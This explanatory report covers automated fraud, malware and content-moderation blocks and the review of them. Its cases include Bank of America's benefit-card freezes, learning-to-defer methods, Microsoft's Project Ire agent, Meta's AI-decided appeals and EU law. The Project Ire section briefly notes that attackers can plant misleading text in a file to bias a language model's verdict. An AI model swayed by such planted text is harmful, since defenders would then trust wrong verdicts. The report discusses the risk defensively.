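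The bank's own telephone lines were little better. From September to December 2020, callers waited more than an hour on average to reach the division that accepted claims, and they could not file online or at a branch. The bank's rejection letters to Californians did not mention the freeze. Until March 2021, holders could bypass the state department only if a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media brought their hardship complaint to the bank's executives. Holders went weeks or months without benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

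The cases still needed review, but the filter moved that work from the bank's investigators to a state agency that could not do it, and the delay hurt the cardholders.

On 18 March 2021 the bank replaced the freeze with a block. A blocked card was just as unusable, but the bank released it once the holder proved their identity directly to the bank. This is a much better design for an overloaded system, because an identity check is quicker than a fraud investigation and the people with the most to lose will ask for the check promptly. But the bank kept rejecting claims using the filter alone for almost three more months, so a holder could recover the card but not the stolen money. The bank stopped a week after the court in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) issued a preliminary injunction over its handling of the California cards.

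In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it another $125 million. The CFPB also ordered compensation, which it estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, and barred the bank from rejecting such claims or freezing such accounts solely because of an automated filter.

The Comptroller's office ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). Two months later, *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that the bank must face trial on claims by more than 100,000 Californians. The plaintiffs' law firm, Altshuler Berzon, alleges in *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion* that the filter rejected every claim about an unauthorised cash-machine withdrawal. If so, the filter could not separate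 victims from fraudsters among those claims, since both report the same kind of withdrawal.

U.S. Bank made a similar choice that summer. It froze benefit cards until holders verified their identities, after what it described as a 40-fold increase in the state benefits it had to distribute. Banking Dive reports that in 2023 the CFPB ordered the bank to pay $20.7 million. That included a $15 million penalty, according to the CFPB's notice ending the order (2025).

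### Learning to defer

A company with too few reviewers can send them the cases where they help most. Chow's rule escalates a case when the classifier is unsure, but the reviewer may be just as unsure. Learning to defer is a method that also estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right. If the classifier has a 70% chance of judging an application correctly and the reviewer has a 60% chance, the classifier should decide. If the classifier's chance is 65% and the reviewer's is 90%, the case should go to the reviewer.

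This rule, taken literally, would send every difficult case to the best analyst. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added a quota for each analyst. Their system, DeCCaF, has a classifier and a model that predicts each analyst's chance of being right on each case. An optimisation program then distributes a whole batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's quota. The model of the analysts needs only one past decision per case, which is what a fraud team's records usually contain.

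They tested it on a public dataset of a million artificial bank account applications. These were modelled on real applications, and 1.1% were fraudulent. A screening model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and the classifier split the decisions on them roughly equally. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 100 flagged applications, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrong rejection as 0.057, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 18 wrong rejections.

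| Who decides the flagged applications | Screening at 5% false positives | Screening at 15% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the bank rejects all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, cases assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and classifier, older learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and classifier, DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

At the 5% screening level, adding analysts and assigning cases to them at random cut the cost of errors by 13%, and assigning the cases well cut it by a further 15%. DeCCaF was significantly better than the older method in five of six combinations of screening level and error costs. In the sixth, where wrong rejections had the lowest cost, the comparison was inconclusive and DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. The reported average saving of 8.4% is roughly the gap between DeCCaF and the older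 method.

The analysts were programs designed to make realistic mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of how much real fraud teams would benefit. In the 5% column's setting, they rejected about 28% of the honest applicants they reviewed, partly because the experiment assumed a low penalty for wrong rejections. A model of the analysts also has no data on how they perform on a new category. Alves and colleagues point out that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving every analyst some random cases, which would also provide fresh data on the analysts.

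### Making escalation depend on the queue

DeCCaF's quotas are fixed for each batch. For a continuous stream, escalation also has to account for the cases already waiting. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. They criticise the usual practice of escalating everything between two fixed thresholds. In a surge, too many posts fall between the thresholds and reviews come late, while in quiet periods reviewers aren't sent posts outside that range, even though they have time to catch mistakes there. Their rule escalates a post only if the expected loss a review would prevent exceeds the estimated harm from the extra delay, which grows with the number of similar posts waiting.

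Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best rule for a language model backed by human experts. Let $c_e$ be the cost of a wrong answer and $M$ the full cost of escalating one more case, including the delay it causes to others. The system should escalate if the model's chance of being right is below

$$1 - \frac{M}{c_e}$$

$M$ can be much larger than the price of a review. The company with 70,000 cases waiting can review 12,000 a day and receives 10,000 new ones. An extra case waits about six days itself and delays the cases behind it until the queue empties 35 days later, which adds about 35 days of waiting in total. If each day a case waits costs $1, the delay costs about $35 and raises the cost of a $5 review to about $40. If a wrong block costs $100, the company should now block automatically when it is more than 60% sure of a threat, instead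 of 95%.

This means accepting many more wrong blocks during a surge, which is uncomfortable but still the better choice on these figures. A company that finds the result unacceptable has set the penalty for a wrong block too low or hired too few reviewers. When the queue is completely full, the system in Saketos and colleagues' model can't escalate anything, so the threshold no longer matters and the machine's answer stands.

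Both papers also account for selective labels, meaning that people learn whether the machine was right only when a case is escalated. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so that it escalates enough cases to learn. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the queue for a post whose review would teach the classifier the most, but never for more than one such post at a time. Such a reservation is probably essential for a new category, because congestion would otherwise cut off the reviews that engineers need to end the surge.

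### Tired reviewers and borrowed verdicts

The analysis so far has assumed that a review is worth the same however busy the reviewer is. Security analysts often speak of alert fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with too many alerts, most of them false. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines it partly by the share of alerts that nobody investigates and the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious. Under this definition, fatigue begins when such figures exceed what the organisation tolerates. The survey names the low base rate of real attacks as a primary cause, as Axelsson had predicted.

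These criteria are easy to measure, but they don't distinguish a shortage of reviewers from reviewer fatigue. In the surge above, half of the new cases go uninvestigated each day even if every reviewer is fully alert. More staff would solve that, but a tired team may also need fewer false alarms.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two errors it produces: people follow wrong advice, and they miss problems that the machine did not flag. In a review queue, the first error turns a false positive into a confirmed threat. Suppose 6,000 of a day's 10,000 reviews concern harmless items that the classifier has marked as threats. Reviewers who misjudge 5% of these leave 300 wrong blocks in place. If they accept the machine's verdict without question in 30% of cases and misjudge 5% of the rest, they leave 2,010. The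 records would then list these items as human-confirmed threats, and engineers might train the next model on them.

The evidence that this happens is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Moderation software adds the same kind of effort when it lets reviewers confirm a removal with one click but requires a written reason to reverse it.

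The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and when other studies of that kind did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker. Professional fraud analysts may therefore be less prone to automation bias than the best-known experiments suggest. Outsourced moderators with a few seconds per post are perhaps closer to the online workers, who also have a reason to hurry.

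Researchers have not settled whether a long queue makes the bias worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and military work, which found that people skipped independent checks more often under mental load. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, notes that earlier findings on time pressure conflict and that the effect may depend on the task.

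A company can measure the bias in its own team as researchers do, by counting how often a reviewer first judges a case correctly and then changes the answer after seeing wrong advice. This requires reviewers to record a verdict before the software shows them the classifier's, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first also reduces over-reliance. Explanations are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance and help mainly when checking the classifier's answer is easier than solving the case alone. Deciding first takes longer, so an overloaded team will be tempted to drop it.

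### Which cases to review first

Taking cases in order of arrival treats a delayed $10 purchase and a frozen month's income alike. Sorting by the chance of an error isn't enough either. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on how likely the machine is to be wrong, how much harm the error would do, whether a reviewer could put it right and what the review costs. One way to combine them is

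$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{chance of error} \times \text{harm} \times \text{chance that review corrects it}}{\text{review time}}$$

The table applies this to four invented cases, assuming that the reviewer always finds the right answer.

| Case and machine's verdict | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Review time | Expected saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit account, frozen | 20% | $2,000 | 20 minutes | $20.00 |
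| Ordinary payment, blocked | 70% | $100 | 5 minutes | $14.00 |
| Unusual program, allowed | 5% | $4,000 | 40 minutes | $5.00 |
| Small payment, blocked | 90% | $10 | 5 minutes | $1.80 |

Sorting cases by chance of error would put the small payment first and the benefit account third. The numbers must also change with time, because freezing an account does more harm in the fourth week than on the first day.

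The measured advantage of such ranking is modest. In the benchmark of *Risk Is Not Review Value*, when people could review 20% of cases, it almost tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure of wrong answers. It did better on another measure, which depended on assumptions about the errors a reviewer can fix. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental AI, found that the best score for ranking changed with review capacity. A method that used the cases' raw features worked best when people could review 5–10% of cases, and Chow's rule worked best at 15–20%.

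In the same study, the share of cases escalated rose from 1.7% to 44% as the assumed harm of a missed case increased across three orders of magnitude. A manager who raises that estimate can overwhelm the review team even if the incoming cases stay the same. When the assumed harm was low, the burden of review slightly exceeded the harm it prevented.

If overload persists, ranking by harm means that cases at the bottom never reach a reviewer. A small shop's blocked payment could stay blocked for good because more urgent cases keep arriving. The ranking also relies on the classifier's estimate of its errors, which is least accurate for new items. Both problems are reasons to reserve some reviews for randomly chosen cases.

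### When no review arrives in time

When 20,000 cases arrive each day and people review 10,000, half get no review, regardless of the order in which cases are reviewed. The company needs a default for the unreviewed cases, and its choice determines whom the backlog harms.

| Default | Who bears the cost | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Victims of the threats that get through | Small payments, mildly suspicious posts |
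| Block | Honest customers, users and developers | Suspected ransomware |
| Hold until a deadline, then allow or block | Everyone who waits, then one of the groups above | Shop orders before shipping |

If 17% of the 10,000 unreviewed cases are malicious, like the new files in the earlier example, allowing them all would cost $680,000 a day at the payment company's prices, and blocking them all would cost $830,000. Reviewing them all would cost $50,000. Choosing to allow rather than block would therefore save $150,000 a day, but having enough reviewers would save another $630,000.

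Attackers will also learn the default. If a platform releases everything after three days, they can flood the queue with odd but harmless uploads and wait for a harmful one to pass unreviewed. If it blocks everything after three days, the same flood gets honest users' posts blocked.

Holding a case is useful only if something can happen in the meantime, such as the customer confirming the payment, other users reporting the same file, or engineers updating the classifier. A deadline doesn't increase the number of cases people can review. If reviewers work in order of arrival under constant overload, everyone waits almost until the deadline and half still get the default. If they take the newest cases first, half are reviewed almost at once and only the other half wait. Nobody waits longer than before, although this order seems unfair to those already in the queue.

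US law sets a default of this kind for disputed electronic payments. A bank has ten business days to investigate a claim. It can generally take up to 45 calendar days, but only if it provisionally credits the customer with the disputed amount within the first ten business days. The bank loses the use of that money while it investigates, which gives it a reason to hire enough investigators. The CFPB found that Bank of America sometimes missed the ten-day limit for Californians' claims without paying the credit on time.

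## Can a second AI system take over the review?

A second AI system can take on extra cases much faster than a company can hire reviewers, and both Microsoft and Meta have begun to give language models work that their analysts and moderators used to do. A second system helps if it examines something the original classifier did not, because one that only repeats the decision with the same information will probably repeat the mistake.

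### How Project Ire examines a file

Project Ire is Microsoft's AI agent for judging suspicious files. An agent of this kind is a language model that calls software tools and uses each result to choose its next step. Microsoft unveiled the prototype on 5 August 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* (2025). It automates reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without the source code its author wrote. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes the process:

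1. Automated tools identify the file's type and structure and mark the parts that deserve attention.
2. Two analysis programs, angr and Ghidra, reconstruct the control flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can run after which.
3. The language model works through the key functions one at a time. It calls tools such as decompilers, which turn machine code back into something readable, and summarises what each function does.
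4. Every finding goes into a log, the chain of evidence, which analysts can later check.
5. A validator compares the claims in the report with this log and with statements from Microsoft's own reverse engineers.
6. The agent issues a final report with a verdict, malicious or benign.

In one of Microsoft's examples, Ire analysed a program built to disable antivirus software and found the code that looks for antivirus processes and shuts them down. It mistook another function for a defence against debugging, but the validator flagged that claim as unsupported. Ire's verdict on the program was still correct, and engineers later fixed the cause of the error by updating the decompiler's rules.

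The validator can catch a claim that goes beyond the evidence, but it can't establish that the verdict is right. Microsoft points out that malware classification has no automatic test of correctness, so only expert review can settle a doubtful case.

Ire's main advantage as a reviewer is that it uses different evidence. It would classify a small developer's new program, which a reputation system might flag, by what the code does. It receives no information about where a file came from or how many people use it.

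### Good results on a favourable mix of files

Microsoft published two tests. One used Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. The other test used nearly 4,000 files that no other automated tool at Microsoft could classify and that were awaiting expert review. These files were all newer than the language models' training data, so the models could not have learned about them in training.

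| | Windows drivers | Unresolved files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 4% |
| Share of files that were malicious (calculated) | about 54% | about 55% |
| Precision if 1% of files were malicious (calculated) | about 30% | about 6% |

The last two rows are calculations from Microsoft's rounded figures. Rearranging the precision formula gives the share of malicious files $b$ from precision $P$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. For the unresolved files,

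$$\frac{b}{1-b} = \frac{P}{1-P}\times\frac{f}{r} = \frac{0.89}{0.11}\times\frac{0.04}{0.26} \approx 1.24$$

so $b$ is about 55%. Rounding means that the true share could lie anywhere from 50% to 60%. If only 1% of the files had been malicious and the error rates had stayed the same, about 15 of every 16 files that Ire flagged would have been harmless.

Microsoft says the results suggest real potential for deployment, which seems fair for a queue like this one. But analysts would still have had to examine about five out of six files. The figures imply that Ire flagged about 650 of the 4,000 files, some 70 of them wrongly. Of the roughly 3,350 it did not flag, about 1,640 (49%) were malicious. A "benign" verdict therefore lowered the chance that a file was malicious only from 55% to 49%, which is not enough to release a file safely.

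Language models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, so Ire may now do much better. Microsoft's *Project Ire*, the project's home page, repeats the driver results and says Ire will ship inside the Defender organisation as Binary Analyzer, but gives no newer error rates.

Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (June 2026) describes a file that the agent caught and most antivirus engines missed. Researchers found the file by searching VirusTotal for relatives of LOTUSLITE, a program that gives attackers remote control of a computer. Only one of 72 engines flagged it at the time, so a reviewer that followed the majority would have let it through. Ire judged it malicious in a single run, and a week later seven of 70 engines flagged it. However, the researchers had picked the file because its behaviour matched known malware, so the case provides no information about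 false positives.

The file also contained a function whose name could mislead a language model. The name suggested that the function dealt with a network driver, but the function only made the program start at login. Ire noted the name as suspicious but didn't claim that the program intercepted network traffic. Microsoft warns that a less thorough agent might have reported the driver activity as fact, and that defenders might then have built detection rules for behaviour that didn't exist. A mistake in a review could therefore start its own cascade. The file also named a known hacking group in plain text. Microsoft notes that such a string can bias a model's verdict, which attackers can exploit by planting misleading text.

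### When a second opinion helps

A reviewing system does not see the same mix of files as the original classifier. It sees only what the classifier flagged, and that usually contains a much larger share of threats. If the classifier's precision is $P_1$, and the reviewer has recall $r_2$ and false-positive rate $f_2$ on the flagged items, the precision $P_2$ of the blocks that both support follows from

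$$\frac{P_2}{1-P_2} = \frac{P_1}{1-P_1}\times\frac{r_2}{f_2}$$

Suppose the antivirus classifier from the earlier example has flagged 990 malicious and 9,990 harmless files. The table shows what happens if a second system reviews them all and releases every file it considers harmless.

| Reviewing system | Malicious files still blocked | Harmless files still blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
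| Ire's error rates on drivers | 822 | 200 | 80% |
| Ire's error rates on unresolved files | 257 | 400 | 39% |
| As on drivers, but misjudges 40% of the harmless files | 822 | 3,996 | 17% |
| Copy of the original classifier | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |

The third row shows the worrying case. A reviewer may misjudge only 2% of all harmless files but 40% of those the classifier has wrongly flagged, because both systems mistake the same features for signs of malware. The company has to test the reviewer on files the classifier got wrong, since a test on randomly chosen files would not reveal this problem. As with two antivirus engines, the benefit of a second system depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the first.

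A review is more likely to avoid the classifier's errors if it uses different evidence, such as a program's behaviour instead of its appearance, or a customer's confirmation instead of the payment record. More time helps when the reviewer uses it to gather such evidence. A classifier that has milliseconds to decide cannot decompile a program, but an agent that can hold the file for longer can. If the reviewer only spends longer on the same information, the gain will probably be smaller.

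In the second row, the reviewer also releases 733 malicious files. A system with low recall should therefore only confirm blocks and leave the remaining files to people. That saves the analysts some work, but it does little to help the developer whose harmless file is still waiting for review.

Security companies also sell agents that triage alerts. Microsoft introduced one in 2025 that sorts the emails employees report as phishing. The risk here is false negatives rather than false positives, because an agent that closes an alert by mistake can hide a real attack. In a hypothetical case, 100 of 10,000 alerts come from real attacks, and an agent closes 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones. Analysts then have 585 alerts to read instead of 10,000, and 99.9% of the closures are correct. But the agent has closed ten alerts about real attacks, and analysts who checked 100 closed alerts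 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none of them. The share of correct closures is therefore a poor measure of such an agent's safety.

### Meta's error rates

In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta put the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both measures describe the same mistakes, but the 0.1% sounds much better because its denominator includes the hundreds of billions of posts that Meta left alone.

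Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that the mistakes came to more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram over three months. Together, that is nearly 53 million, or about 570,000 a day.

Late that year, a bug caused false positives to rise by more than 100% for what Meta called "a very brief period" (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). Meta did not say how long the period lasted or which component was at fault. At the previous quarter's rate, each day of doubled errors would have added more than half a million wrong removals. A quarterly average can easily hide a cascade, because each such day would have lowered the quarter's average precision by only about 0.1 percentage points.

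Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. Instagram's figure seems to have improved noticeably, and newer AI models may have contributed, but Meta doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes. Meta's definition of precision also covers removed content, so these figures don't show how many account bans were wrong.

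The measured precision of removals depends on who decides which removals in a sample were mistakes. Meta has acknowledged this kind of effect for prevalence, the share of content views that involve violating material. Its estimates shifted after it changed how it trains reviewers. In March 2026 it said it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If a company used similar models to remove posts and to measure the precision of the removals, a mistaken removal would be counted as correct whenever both models made the same error.

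### From moderators to language models

The same month, Meta (2026) announced that it would hand more content enforcement to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In one early test, AI systems found twice as many posts offering or seeking sex as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to deploy each system only once it consistently did better than existing methods.

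According to the announcement, people would keep "a key role" in the most serious decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published alongside it, goes further and lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks of its expert teams. The difference matters because a person who sets the policy for an AI system, or checks some of its decisions, could be said to play a key role in appeals without deciding any.

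By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). These figures cover review requests of all kinds, so they don't show how many account appeals a machine decided.

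In July the New York Times described Meta users who had lost their accounts and could not reach a person. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) retells several of the cases. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, taught English to nearly a million followers until Meta flagged their accounts for fraud in March. A week later Meta rejected their appeal and told them they could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition that asks Meta, among other things, to let humans review appeals.

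Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. If the hackers had posted such material, even a careful and intelligent reviewer who looked only at the posts would have upheld the ban. The evidence that could have cleared Rodney was in the login records and her explanation. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

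Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. iFeng's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese report on the same article, specifies that the older tools were also AI. The reply is a reasonable defence of the new models, which didn't make those bans. But it doesn't answer the complaint about appeals, because the age of the tool that banned an account is irrelevant to whether a person considered the appeal.

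### Why fewer mistakes are not enough for appeals

Even if the 13% is accurate, it compares average performance, and an appeal needs a reviewer who is right where the original decision was wrong. Suppose staff would wrongly remove 100 posts from some set, the new model wrongly removes 87, and all 87 users appeal. If the same model decides the appeals from the same information and repeats 90% of its errors, about 78 wrong removals stay in place. If staff decide the appeals and misjudge 20% of these posts, about 17 do. Staff do much better here despite being less accurate overall, because their mistakes differ from the model's.

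The advantage shrinks if people and models make the same mistakes, which there is some reason to expect. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that Meta's models learned from human reviewers' past decisions. Models trained this way can pick up the reviewers' habitual errors. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that the training data included decisions on appeals. Those are probably better labels than ordinary removals, since somebody had already objected. But such data also contain errors, as in the Colombian cartoon case, where a user's appeal failed.

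Some employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the new systems handle nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they also said some of the remaining teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff. Meta responded with the same 13% and 10% figures. Both accounts could be true, because a model can be better on average and still be worse in some languages or on satire, and the staff who deal with complaints would mostly see its failures.

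Later cases make it harder to blame the whole problem on old tools. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026, six months after Meta's promise about appeals. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, says that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and barred her from appealing again. She could reach only chatbots. How Meta decided the appeal has not been established, but a few minutes is little time for a person to examine a 20-year-old account.

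Better-known users got help sooner. In October, Meta's automated protections wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action. Wallace reports that the account was visible again after about 90 minutes. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said that its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles in intense bursts. It has not said whether a rule or a learned model was responsible. In Brazil, Meta told an electoral court examining complaints from a presidential campaign that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Fast human review is evidently possible for a few important accounts, but it is difficult to provide for everyone else.

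### Outside reviewers without evidence

Users in the EU can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre could examine the content in nearly 3,000 of them, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. These cases include complaints about harmful posts that platforms had left up. Where the centre could examine a post that a platform had removed, it overturned the removal 52% of the time.

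This is consistent with Meta's precision of about 91%, because people whose posts broke the rules have less reason to dispute a removal. If 9% of removals were wrong, and wrongly treated users were ten times as likely to dispute them, about half of the disputed removals would be wrong. The factor of ten is an assumption, but the example shows that both figures can be correct.

Account bans went much worse. More than 5,000 disputes about them were eligible, but platforms supplied the relevant content so rarely that the centre could review fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those. Rahman-Jones reports in *Meta fails to respond to 98% of EU user ban appeals* that Meta supplied evidence in fewer than 100 of 4,600 cases. Some platforms told the centre they could not find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile.

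When a platform sends nothing, the centre decides for the user by default. It did this 7,378 times across all types of dispute. The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision, so a user can win and remain banned. A default decision also doesn't show whether the original ban was correct, so engineers can't use it to find an error in a classifier. The 35% may not hold for the thousands of bans that nobody examined.

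The Oversight Board took its first case about an account ban at Meta's request. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban on 4 June 2026 in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*. The case was about missed threats, because Meta acted on the pictures only after the journalist had complained twice through employees she knew.

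But more than 750 public comments raised the opposite problem. Many came from people who said that Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted, or had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these accounts anecdotal, and its current rules don't let it hear such users' appeals. It still concluded from them that an appeal is ineffective if a company runs "the same decision through the same automated process" with the same inputs. It said that users should be able to give written reasons, and that human reviewers should have priority in reviewing borderline cases. The Board accepts that better AI can make reviews more accurate. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations for Meta to accept or reject.

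### What European law requires

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a removal or an account suspension. Platforms must handle complaints diligently and reverse decisions that turn out to be unfounded. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, which platforms may not make solely by automated means. If software alone rejected the Hansons' appeal, that rejection would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

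The rule applies to the complaint, so a platform may still ban an account automatically and involve a person only afterwards. It doesn't specify how long that person must spend on a case or what evidence they must see, and it's unclear how much they have to do. A moderator who confirms an AI system's recommendation with one click has taken part in the decision, but may have contributed nothing to it. Article 20 exempts small companies and covers only services that spread users' content to the public, so antivirus programs, email quarantines and declined payments fall outside it.

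In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult to report illegal content. It also objected that users apparently could not add explanations or evidence to their appeals, which would deprive a reviewer of the information the original system lacked. Meta denies breaking the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*.

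Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies more broadly in banking and payments. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Freezing a bank account would very probably have such effects, but declining a payment for a pair of shoes probably would not. The right belongs to individuals, so a company can't invoke it when an antivirus product quarantines its programs.

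The regulation makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that another law authorises. Its preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of the last. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. None of this requires anyone to confirm a block before it takes effect.

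Courts have made the rule harder to avoid. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A fraud score that a bank follows almost automatically might also count. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam heard the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court ruled that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. A company that wants to rely on human review in court may therefore need records of what its reviewers examined and how often they overruled the machine.

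## How can a system limit the damage of an action that proves wrong?

European law doesn't require a person to confirm a block before it takes effect, and often nobody would have time to do so. Some wrong blocks will therefore last for minutes or weeks before a reviewer reaches them. The harm they do in the meantime depends on what the system did to the item and whether anyone can undo it.

### Between allowing and deleting

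An operator has many choices between letting a suspicious item through and destroying it. The table lists eight, roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Action | Example | How to undo it | What a wrong action still costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Record that a file matched a detection | Nothing to undo | Analysts' time |
| Warn | Put a banner on an email | Remove the banner | Whatever people did because of it |
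| Ask for verification | Have a customer confirm a purchase | The customer confirms | A minute, or a lost sale |
| Slow down | Limit how far a post spreads | Lift the limit | Lost readers |
| Hold | Keep a file closed or a payment waiting | Release it | The effects of the delay |
| Isolate | Cut a computer off from the network | Reconnect it | Lost work |
| Quarantine | Move a file to a locked store | Put it back | Whatever failed without it |
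| Delete | Erase a file or an account | Restore a copy, if one exists | Possibly everything |

The order is only approximate, since isolating a computer for a day can do more harm than permanently quarantining one unimportant file. Even a warning can do lasting damage, as when people who doubted links to Adobe documents exposed the documents on a public analysis service.

If a wrong action costs its victim $h$ dollars for each hour it stands, somebody reverses it after $T$ hours, and harm worth $R$ remains, then the cost of a wrong block in Chow's rule is

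$$C_B = h\,T + R$$

A reversible action is therefore mild only if someone reverses it soon. For example, Bank of America's change from a freeze to a block helped cardholders only because it could shorten $T$.

Antivirus software can usually restore a quarantined file within minutes, provided that someone notices the file is missing and the computer still works. Deletion is riskier, although a vendor can sometimes replace what was deleted. After the DigiCert incident, Hanspal wrote that Defender's corrected update should restore the deleted certificates automatically. But Notebookcheck reported that administrators who restrict updates had to check manually, and some users still saw the alert with a later version of the definitions.

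An email is as easy to restore as a file, but the recipient often doesn't know it is missing. Microsoft says its software can reclassify messages delivered in the last 48 hours and remove them without notifying the recipient. By default, suspected phishing goes to the junk folder, where the recipient can find it. High-confidence phishing goes to quarantine, and only an administrator can release it.

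A payment firm can release a held payment at once, but it cannot recover a declined purchase after the customer has gone to another shop. A platform can restore a post or an account quickly if it has kept the data, but the views lost in the meantime are not recovered. Instagram restored the No Kings account after only about 90 minutes, but those minutes fell on the coalition's national day of action.

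A mild action can also be worth taking at a lower probability of a threat. In the earlier payment example, a wrong block cost $100 and a missed fraud cost $400. Suppose asking the customer to confirm a purchase costs an honest customer $2 worth of trouble and lets one fraud in ten through. The expected cost of asking is $2(1-p) + 40p$, where $p$ is the probability of fraud. Asking is cheaper than allowing when $p$ is above about 0.6%, and cheaper than blocking when $p$ is below 71%. For the 1,000 payments with a 30% chance of fraud, asking would cost $13,400, compared with $70,000 for blocking them all.

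### Ten seconds for an unknown file

Microsoft Defender keeps an unfamiliar file closed while its cloud service examines it, a feature Microsoft calls "block at first sight". The feature applies to programs, scripts and macros from the internet, according to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*. If the service classifies the file as malicious, Defender blocks it every time it appears again.

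The hold lasts ten seconds by default, and Microsoft lets administrators extend it to 60. If no verdict has arrived by then, the file can run. This limits the damage of a false alarm, but it also lets malware run if the analysis takes longer than the hold.

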